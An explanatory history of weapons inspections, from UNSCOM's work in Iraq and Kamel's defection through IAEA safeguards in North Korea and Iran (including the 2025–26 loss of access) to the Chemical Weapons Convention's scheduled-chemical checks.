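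Kamel said that Iraq had kept blueprints and missile moulds, and that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two Scud launchers as a first step towards resuming production.

The inspectors had reasons to be careful with Kamel's testimony. He had run the weapons programmes and helped to plan the deception. He first told Smidovich that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then said it was before the inspectors came. He also denied that Iraq had a crash plan in 1990 to use reactor fuel in a bomb, although Iraq had by then admitted it to the IAEA. Pauly lists the crash plan among Kamel's revelations, but the notes of this meeting record his denial. Kamel was essentially right about the destruction, however, and as a defector who said he would work against the regime, he had little reason to protect it.

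The public heard only about the deception Kamel had exposed. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed* recounts that President George W. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, both cited Kamel when they made the case against Iraq. His statement that the weapons had been destroyed became public in early 2003, when *Newsweek* obtained the notes, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*. By then Kamel had been dead for seven years and could not be questioned further. His statement did not prove that the weapons were gone, but anyone who cited him as an authority on Iraq's weapons should have mentioned it.

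### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the problem Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 to 2003. If they revealed more about their past weapons, they would prove that their earlier declarations were false and make it less likely that the sanctions would end. If they continued to deny everything, the sanctions would also stay.

She argues that poor control inside the government made this worse. Saddam's subordinates did not reliably do what he wanted. According to Pauly's summary of her work, they feared that new disclosures would anger him even when he had authorised them. Kamel told the inspectors that weapons staff had been asked to keep documents at home. After Kamel fled, even Iraq's top leaders were unsure what he could reveal, and an official had to list the programmes Kamel knew about and note whether Iraq had declared them. A government in this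 position could give inspectors a false or incomplete answer without intending to.

The CIA later decided that the documents at the chicken farm were a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to come clean, and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, the disclosures revealed biological bombs and warheads that the UN had not fully suspected, so Western analysts concluded that Iraq was even better at lying than they had thought. The CIA's 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*, faulted the agency's analysts for not considering events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive. In a passage of the review reproduced in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), the CIA concedes that by late 1995 Iraq's account of its weapons was mostly true.

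Pauly accepts the cheater's dilemma but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. A threat can persuade a government to obey only if the government believes that obeying will end the punishment, and Iraq's leaders increasingly did not believe this. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. At a private meeting shortly before Iraq broke with the inspectors in 1998, he said Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw".

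Saddam also wanted to protect himself. UNSCOM's investigation of concealment had reached the units that guarded him, and Kamel had given it another reason to look there by saying that the launchers were with the Special Guards. Anything inspectors learned about these units could help Saddam's enemies, so Iraq had a strong motive to keep inspectors out even if there was nothing to find. UNSCOM could not tell from a refusal of access alone whether Iraq was hiding anything.

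A once-popular theory holds that Saddam kept others unsure about his weapons to frighten Iran, Israel or his opponents at home. Pauly finds no new support for it in the captured records. In the recordings he quotes, Iraqi officials worry more about what the United States will do if they confess. Fear of confessing and fear for Saddam's safety explain most of Iraq's behaviour without assuming he was bluffing, although he may have had several motives at once.

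### UNMOVIC returns

In a December 1999 resolution, the Security Council created UNMOVIC and offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation. France, Russia and China abstained. The Washington Institute noted that the new body had less independence than UNSCOM because the Council was much more involved in managing it. Iraq did not let UNMOVIC's inspectors in until November 2002, after the Council had passed a tougher resolution and while the United States was threatening war.

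Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA in 1991, now headed UNMOVIC. He later described an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people for interviews. On 14 February 2003 he told the Council that his inspectors had found no chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraq had handed over the air force record that its officials had taken back from an inspector in 1998. The record suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the agent existed, but he did not rule it out.

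On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than chemical inspectors and could be more definite, because a state restarting a nuclear programme would need enrichment plants, specialised equipment and large amounts of power, whereas old chemical shells could be stored in any warehouse.

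In about three and a half months of inspections, UNMOVIC found one violation and reported no false ones. Iraq's new Al Samoud 2 missile could fly about 30 km beyond the legal limit of 150 km. According to UNMOVIC, it was 760 mm in diameter, well above the 600 mm limit that UNSCOM had set, so inspectors could have detected the violation with the tape-measure rule. Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision shortly before the war.

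### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Survey Group, which the United States set up in May 2003, could go anywhere in occupied Iraq. Kay led it at first. According to the Acronym Institute, his interim report that October described remnants of old programmes and a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological research, but no weapons. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, took over in 2004 and published the full report on 30 September.

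Duelfer's report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there were no credible signs it had resumed making chemical munitions. Governments that distrusted Saddam were therefore wrong about the weapons he had. But they were right to distrust his intentions, since the Iraq Survey Group also judged that he wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran.

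Some old weapons had survived. The most significant was a sarin artillery shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb. Between 2004 and 2011, American forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions dating from the 1980s. The Survey Group attributed some of the earlier finds to abandoned stocks. Some of the weapons missing from Iraq's accounts had thus been neither destroyed nor deliberately hidden, and Iraq may not have known where they were. Kamel's "all" and Saddam's "not even one screw" were not strictly true, though Iraq had no usable arsenal.

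### Had the inspections worked?

Inspections had arguably succeeded, though few people noticed. Iraq destroyed its hidden weapons under pressure from inspections, sanctions and the threat of war, and did not rebuild them. UNMOVIC's cautious reports were closer to the truth than the estimates of governments with far larger intelligence services.

The opposing view is that inspections could never have produced confidence, because Iraq had destroyed the evidence. UNMOVIC had broad inspection rights, good instruments and experienced specialists, but it lacked information, and inspectors could not recover records that nobody had kept. The Survey Group did better partly because it held captured records and could question officials after the regime had fallen. An inspectorate working with a government in power cannot expect either advantage. Even then, the old gaps in Iraq's accounting remained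 unresolved. Iraqi scientists in American custody were surprised when a former inspector asked about these gaps, because they had assumed the gaps were only a pretext.

Inspectors could not establish what had happened to every weapon made before 1991, and more time would probably not have changed that. But they could make new weapons difficult for Iraq to build and check that it was not building any at the sites they monitored. That uncertainty about old stocks mattered less each year, because some agents decay. Soon after UNMOVIC's creation, the Washington Institute judged Iraq unlikely to be stockpiling chemical weapons, because Iraq had found them dangerous to store and had used them almost as soon as it made them. A policy of containing Iraq could have worked despite uncertainty about old stocks, unlike one that required Iraq to prove it had no weapons.

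### From "unaccounted for" to "probably has"

In October 2002, before UNMOVIC had begun inspections, American intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them. They also said that it had biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. A presidential commission later wrote that "These assessments were all wrong." UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had reported gaps in Iraq's accounts, but the agencies treated what was unaccounted for as a probable stock.

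Iraq's attempts to cooperate could look like concealment. In his February 2003 speech to the Security Council, Powell presented as obstruction an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to "nerve agents". According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a Pentagon study of captured records concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the conversation. Iraq was trying to cooperate, but its past conduct made the order sound like a cover-up.

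It is unclear how much difference better findings would have made. Bush said publicly in April 2002 that Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians of the war into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared that Iraq's weapons might reach terrorists, the other that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. A more convincing account of what Iraq did with its weapons in 1991 might have weakened the case for war if the first school is right. If the second is right, the invasion would probably have gone ahead even if Iraq had produced every missing document.

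## Nuclear inspections after Iraq, 1992–2026

In May 1992, while the Action Team was still working in Iraq, other IAEA inspectors began visiting North Korea. They worked under an ordinary safeguards agreement, without the special rights the Security Council had given the agency in Iraq. Within months they could show that North Korea's first declaration was false, because laboratory analysis of plutonium traces revealed more than North Korea seems to have expected.

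### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. On 4 May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity. It said it had separated the plutonium in a single experiment in March 1990, using damaged fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre.

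Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the sealed cabinets in which operators had handled the material. Laboratories then dated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium and so restarts the clock. After t years, the ratio between the two is approximately:

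americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after separation, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in March 1990, every sample should have shown the same age. The laboratories found several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239, so each batch of fuel has its own ratio. When operators dissolve the fuel to extract the plutonium, they leave a little behind in the waste, with the same ratio as the plutonium they extract. At Yongbyon the ratios did not match, which meant that some of the waste had come from fuel whose plutonium North Korea had not shown the inspectors, and that the plutonium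 had come from fuel whose waste they had not seen.

Neither test showed how much plutonium was missing, since a ratio is the same for a gram as for a kilogram. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs. To make their own estimate, the inspectors needed to measure the rest of the waste. American satellite pictures showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Workers had covered one with soil and trees, and had buried the lower floor of a building at the other. The Office of Technology Assessment points out, however, that American officials would almost certainly not have been able to visit the plants where the IAEA took samples.

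On 9 February 1993 Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military and had no nuclear purpose. On 22 February the Board of Governors looked at the satellite pictures in a closed session, a sharp change for an agency that had kept its distance from intelligence services. Three days later it gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May called on the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still did not admit inspectors to the two sites.

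Inspectors could also have measured selected fuel rods from the reactor to work out whether this was the original fuel or whether North Korea had already replaced much of it and extracted the plutonium. But in May and June 1994 operators unloaded about 8,000 rods without keeping a usable record of where each had been, which destroyed the evidence. That October North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants. Inspectors watched the freeze until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

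The inspectors had the expertise and instruments to catch North Korea, and governments had supplied the information they lacked. They also had the legal right to request the inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the IAEA cannot compel a state to admit inspectors, though the Security Council can, in principle by force. In 1993 the Council was not willing to compel North Korea.

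### Programme 93+2

Inspectors in South Africa faced the same kind of question, but with a much more helpful government. South Africa had run an enrichment plant outside safeguards for years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA had to judge whether the country's declaration of past production was complete. In March 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

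Rich Hooper, the IAEA official who had once searched for the origin of the habit of checking only declared material, took part in the inspections in Iraq and South Africa. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations between former inspectors, he describes how the reforms began. In the autumn of 1991, Blix enlarged the agency's advisory group on safeguards from 14 members to 20 and asked it for recommendations. After the group reported in April 1993, the Board wanted to know what the recommendations would cost and what legal powers they would need. In December it approved a plan of work with Hooper as manager. The plan was called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to finish in 1995, before a conference that would decide the future of the treaty.

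Hooper thought the most important lesson of Iraq was that every part of its weapons programme had started at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA already visited. He concluded that inspectors first had to establish that nothing undeclared was going on at known sites. He also wanted them to track a state's equipment purchases and to be able to talk to the people who did the work.

Some of the reforms needed no new law. From 1992 the IAEA asked states for the design of a nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, states normally had until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. In 1995 the IAEA's Board agreed that inspectors could take environmental samples wherever they already had access. Wider access required a new agreement with each state, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model for these agreements, the Additional Protocol.

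| | Standard agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories making listed equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors can go | Strategic points, on routine visits | Anywhere on a nuclear site and to other declared places; elsewhere to take environmental samples |
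| Notice for access | 24 hours to a week, with some unannounced visits | 24 hours, or 2 hours for another building on a site they are already visiting |
| Trade the state reports | Nuclear material | Also exports of listed equipment |

The list of factories a state must declare includes any that make electromagnetic separators like Iraq's.

These powers have limits. Inspectors must have a reason for each visit, such as a question about the state's declaration, and cannot systematically check every building. A state can cover equipment to protect commercial or military secrets. If it cannot admit inspectors to an undeclared place, it may try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location. Above all, the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states had brought it into force by the mid-2020s, but a few with substantial nuclear industries, including Brazil and Argentina, had not.

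Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's office for Iraq, claims in *Timeline IRAQ* that inspectors with such authority in 1991 would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. He is probably right, since inspectors who were there to count reactor fuel could have asked to see Building 80 at two hours' notice. The protocol would have been less useful at Tarmiya, because Iraq would have left the site off any declaration and inspectors would first have needed somebody to tell them about it.

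The IAEA therefore also changed how it collects and uses information. Analysts now assess each state as a whole, checking whether its declarations, inspection results, trade records, press reports, scientific papers, satellite photographs and intelligence from governments are consistent with one another. For example, a state that publishes research on centrifuges but declares no centrifuge work would need to explain the discrepancy.

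From about 2012, some governments, led by Russia, complained that the new approach of judging states by an overall picture gave IAEA officials too much discretion and let hostile intelligence services influence their conclusions. The IAEA answered that it would use the same method for all states and check outside information before relying on it. Russia's complaint about discretion had some merit. But the IAEA cannot look for undeclared plants with a fixed formula, because a formula for sampling material works only where inspectors know the material exists.

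### From a cloth to an isotope ratio

Environmental sampling was the most important new tool. Nuclear plants release tiny particles even when they are well run. In an enrichment plant, a little uranium gas escapes whenever operators connect or disconnect equipment, and it reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles that settle on surfaces and clothes.

Two inspectors usually take the samples, using a kit that technicians packed in a clean room because dust from an earlier job could lead to a false accusation. One wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 cm square while the other handles the bags. They prefer places that cleaners miss, such as ledges and ventilation ducts. They seal each cloth in two bags and keep spare cloths from the same spot in case of a dispute. The samples travel under code numbers so the laboratory does not know which country they came from.

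The IAEA's laboratories near Vienna first screen the cloths for radioactivity, then analyse them or send them to approved laboratories in member states. Analysts take the particles off the cloth and spread them on a small disc. To find the few that contain uranium, they can cover the disc with plastic film and put both in a reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the film that show where the uranium particles are. The analysts pick out a particle, heat it until its atoms become electrically charged, and sort the atoms by mass in a magnetic field. Iraq's separators used the same principle on a much larger scale. In a newer method, analysts fire a beam of charged atoms at the disc and measure the material the beam knocks loose.

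A single particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across is enough to measure the proportion of uranium-235. It weighs about 5 trillionths of a gram but contains around 10 billion uranium atoms.

Analysts measure particles one at a time because an average can hide the evidence. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium, with 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 80 per cent. If a laboratory dissolved them all together, it would measure:

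(999 × 0.7 + 1 × 80) / 1,000 ≈ 0.78 per cent

This is barely different from natural uranium, whereas the single particle would show at once that someone had handled uranium suitable for a bomb.

Baute calls this one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification, but it has weaknesses. A particle doesn't show how much material a plant made, and it is usually too small for inspectors to determine its age. It may also have arrived on second-hand equipment. Results can take weeks or months. The method can't detect work that uses no nuclear material, such as testing centrifuges empty or designing the explosive parts of a bomb. Inspectors also have to be in the right building to take a sample.

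### Kalaye Electric

The method had its best-known success in Tehran. In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had made centrifuge parts in a workshop belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, but denied ever testing centrifuges there with uranium. Iran let inspectors see only part of the site in March and did not let them take samples until August. By then workers had extensively renovated the building, and the inspectors warned that this might affect the results.

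The samples nevertheless contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Through ordinary accounting, the inspectors also found that about 1.9 kg of uranium gas was missing from two small cylinders. Iran had imported the gas in 1991 without reporting it. It first blamed leaking valves for the loss, but in October 2003 it admitted that it had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002.

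The admission did not explain the highly enriched particles, because small tests of that kind could not have produced them. Iran said they had come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts, bought through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In 2005 Pakistan supplied similar parts for comparison, and the IAEA concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium. The particles had proved Iran's declaration false, but the inspectors needed another government's help to learn where they came from. Without that help, they might have suspected Iran of enriching uranium to levels it had never reached.

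### Plants that others found

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly named a secret site at Natanz, where Iran was building a large underground enrichment plant. Without that disclosure, the IAEA would not have been asking about Kalaye in 2003. The unreported uranium and the tests at Kalaye broke Iran's safeguards agreement, but the construction at Natanz did not in itself break it, because Iran had refused to accept the new rule on early design information.

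The inspectors missed Libya's programme more completely. They had visited its research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, for years while Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's network and obtained drawings of a nuclear weapon. In 2003 Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in October Italian authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya announced that it was giving up the programme. The IAEA learned of the programme from the governments involved.

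Neither Iran nor Libya had accepted the Additional Protocol at the time, as defenders of the reforms can fairly point out, but accepting it would not have helped inspectors work out where to look. Nothing they found at Tajura pointed to the smuggling network, and Libya could just as easily have left the centrifuges out of the longer declaration the protocol requires.

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria's eastern desert. The United States told the IAEA the following April that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found man-made uranium particles although Syria had cleared the ruins. Syria refused further visits. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, but it did not request a special inspection. After North Korea's refusal, officials had good reason to doubt that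 Syria would face consequences for refusing one.

Outside information also drove the later investigations in Iran. From 2002 to 2015, the IAEA investigated Iran's covert work. It paused while a nuclear deal was in effect, then started a major new investigation in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, 2025). In 2018, Israel revealed that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and its prime minister named a storage site at Turquzabad, on the edge of the city. Iran emptied the site, but inspectors found uranium particles there in 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025), the IAEA eventually identified four places where Iran had kept material or done work that it should have declared. The agency found no evidence of a secret programme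 still under way.

In each of these cases, a hostile government or an exile group made the accusation, and the IAEA's samples then provided evidence that other states could accept. The inspectors were much better at confirming secret nuclear work than at discovering it. This record may understate their success, because nobody can count the plants that governments decided not to build for fear of being caught.

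### Iran cuts back access, 2019–2025

For a few years Iran accepted closer inspection than any other country. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, it limited its enrichment, applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and let the IAEA watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages.

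On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that inspectors could still visit the declared nuclear plants but not the centrifuge workshops, and that in June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal.

The IAEA thereby lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from cameras, seals and measurements that shows nothing has changed since the last inspection. It had been recording the production of rotors, the spinning tubes inside centrifuges, to estimate how many centrifuges Iran could build. By June 2025, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in its declared plants, but nobody outside Iran could say how many others it had made. The IAEA does not expect to fill that gap in its records.

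Inspections at the declared plants remained frequent, however. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) describes them as almost daily. Inspectors were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. They knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium but much less about whether Iran had undeclared centrifuges elsewhere.

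Pressure from the Board did little to restore access. When Western governments sponsored a critical resolution in November 2024, Iran retaliated by announcing a fourfold increase in its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day.

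### The uranium after the strikes

The strikes lasted until 24 June, and American aircraft joined in on the 22nd. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency's figures for Iran's uranium therefore stop at 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the following estimates for uranium in the form of gas compound that centrifuges use:

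| Enrichment | Estimated stock, 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the IAEA worked out the rest from operating records. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

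Very little further enrichment would make this uranium suitable for weapons. Engineers measure enrichment effort in units of separative work. On ordinary assumptions about waste, it takes about 220 units to turn natural uranium into 1 kg enriched to 90 per cent, and all but two or three of those are needed to reach 60 per cent. A plant far smaller than Natanz could do the remaining enrichment.

By November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the IAEA usually aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month. They knew that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in tunnels at Isfahan before the strikes. On 13 June 2025 Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, which might have included moving some of them. In February 2026 the IAEA told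 Iran that commercial satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying, if anything. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

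The new enrichment plant is even harder to assess. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels, but the IAEA told its members on 13 November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant 17 months earlier without giving enough information to locate it.

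Two attempts to restore full inspections failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's November report, describes the second attempt. Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June under which Iran might dilute its enriched uranium inside the country while the IAEA watched. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

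After the 2025 strikes, inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant at the end of August and later visited some other sites that the strikes had not hit, including the Tehran research reactor. They stopped work when the second round of attacks began in February 2026. Since then Iran has let them only into Bushehr, in June, September and October. Iran did not open any other site after the Board referred it to the Security Council in September 2026. In November the IAEA repeated that it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Tabnak stresses that this describes what inspectors can verify and does not show that Iran has diverted any.

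### Iran's objections and the IAEA's answer

Iran argues that inspections have become dangerous to the inspected state. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2026 that Iran would not disclose details of its nuclear material while under threat of attack, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026) from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran. He said Iran would judge each inspection request separately. He also claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend safeguards but had not yet used it. Iran suggested that a recent US offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

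Iran, China and Russia jointly complained that IAEA warnings had come before both rounds of attacks and had helped the attackers justify them. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, likewise writes that the Board's finding of June 2025 seemed to start the escalation that led to the strikes. The warnings did come first, but the IAEA had not reported an active weapons programme, and a finding that Iran had failed to cooperate did not oblige any state to attack it.

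The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, though it has offered to take account of Iran's security concerns. The United States, Britain, France and Germany are less accommodating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board meeting of 19 November 2026. They said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

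Iran's fear is reasonable in the case of its uranium. An accurate report of where the uranium is would greatly help a government planning another strike, and UNSCOM's history gives Iran grounds to doubt promises of confidentiality. But the fear does not explain why Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021, four years before anyone bombed its main plants. It also does not fully explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor since February 2026, because the reactor's location is publicly known and inspectors had visited it after the 2025 strikes.

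### Which shortages remained

The reforms did most to relieve one of the four shortages that caused inspectors to fall behind before 1991, the lack of instruments, as the particles from Kalaye showed. The agency's know-how also improved, but it was easy to lose. Baute recalls that so many of the Action Team's staff left at the end of 1993 that only the leader remained to provide continuity, and newcomers had to rebuild their predecessors' knowledge. In response, the team recorded what it knew in databases, which helped when inspections resumed in 2002 after another large turnover.

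Inspectors gained access to far more information but still depended on others for the most important tips. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1995 that the IAEA was not an intelligence organisation, and that its success in finding hidden plants would depend on governments' willingness to share what they knew. It also noted that member states had allowed the agency's budget no real growth since 1985, so any new search for undeclared plants would take money from counting declared material.

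Inspectors' authority changed the least, because states can still decide how much of it to grant. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this the most fundamental limit on improving safeguards. Baute, writing as an IAEA official, is more optimistic. He argues that inspectors can get an accurate picture if they are technically strong and politically independent, if governments support them, and if the inspected state does what they ask. The IAEA's March 2003 assessment of Iraq supports his view, since it turned out to be correct. But a state with something to hide has the most reason to refuse what inspectors ask. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared work in Iran unless Iran applies the Additional Protocol, and Iran has been free to stop applying it.

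Inspectors who regained access would not be able to recover everything they had missed. Baute warned that during the four years without inspections in Iraq, satellite pictures and defectors' stories could not establish what was happening, and governments assumed the worst. In Iran, returning inspectors could measure whatever uranium they were shown. If they found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. It might be in a collapsed tunnel, have leaked from broken cylinders, or be in an undeclared workshop. Environmental samples could show that uranium had been in the tunnel, but not how much was still there when the bombs fell.

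## Chemical agents missing from the treaty's lists, 1992–2020

Nuclear inspectors look mainly for uranium and plutonium. Chemical inspectors have no such short list, because many chemicals can poison people and chemists keep making new ones. When negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, they left a group of Soviet nerve agents, now known as Novichoks, off its lists. Member states agreed to add them only in 2019, after an attacker used one in an English city.

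### A broad ban with narrower checks

The Convention treats every toxic chemical and its precursors as chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and has them in types and amounts that suit that purpose. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, chlorine is allowed for disinfecting drinking water, but anyone who fills a bomb with it has made a chemical weapon. Tucker explains in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that negotiators adapted the criterion from the 1972 treaty on biological weapons because they expected any list of banned agents to go out of date quickly.

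Inspectors cannot check how everyone intends to use every chemical, so the negotiators based routine checks on three lists, called schedules. A state must declare plants that make listed chemicals above certain quantities. It must also declare many plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

| Category | What it covers | Routine checks |
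|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and precursors with no significant commercial use, such as mustard, sarin and VX | The closest scrutiny |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with commercial uses in small quantities | Less scrutiny; the treaty requires sampling |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with commercial uses in large quantities | Lighter still; sampling only if the state agrees |
| Other plants | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Visits to a small fraction each year; sampling only if the state agrees |

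The negotiators put a chemical in Schedule 1 only if they knew that someone had turned it into a weapon or stockpiled it. Every warfare agent on the list was therefore more than 20 years old when the Convention took effect in April 1997. The rule excluded chemicals that were only rumoured to be weapons, but it also meant the list would always omit agents that a programme had managed to keep secret.

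### Choosing which plants to visit

By November 2006, 77 states had declared 5,225 of the "other plants", more than five times the number of declared plants making listed chemicals. About 10 to 15 per cent of them had flexible equipment that might be able to produce warfare agents or precursors. The OPCW uses a computer program to choose which plants to inspect, balancing each plant's location against its features and the work done there.

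Inspectors had little time for these visits. In 2005 they spent 15,519 working days watching states destroy old weapons, 1,379 at plants making listed chemicals and 1,272 at the other plants. States finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, which freed some staff. For 2024 and 2025 the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year, 130 of them at the other plants. If there were still as many of these plants as in 2006, visits to the average one would be 40 years apart, though the program does not treat them all equally.

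More visits would cause political problems. When members reviewed the treaty in 2003, Pakistan argued that inspectors should not neglect listed chemicals to check "relatively harmless" ones. Tucker notes that developing countries have few plants making listed chemicals but many making unlisted ones, so they would have to host more of the inspections.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The computer can choose only from plants that states have declared, so the negotiators added short-notice challenge inspections to cover undeclared ones. If a state made an unlisted agent at an undeclared plant, Tucker writes, a challenge inspection would be the only way to detect it. In 2003 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, similarly warned that the number of dangerous unlisted chemicals had grown significantly, and that no existing inspection could catch a state using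 them as weapons, "perhaps with the exception of challenge inspection".

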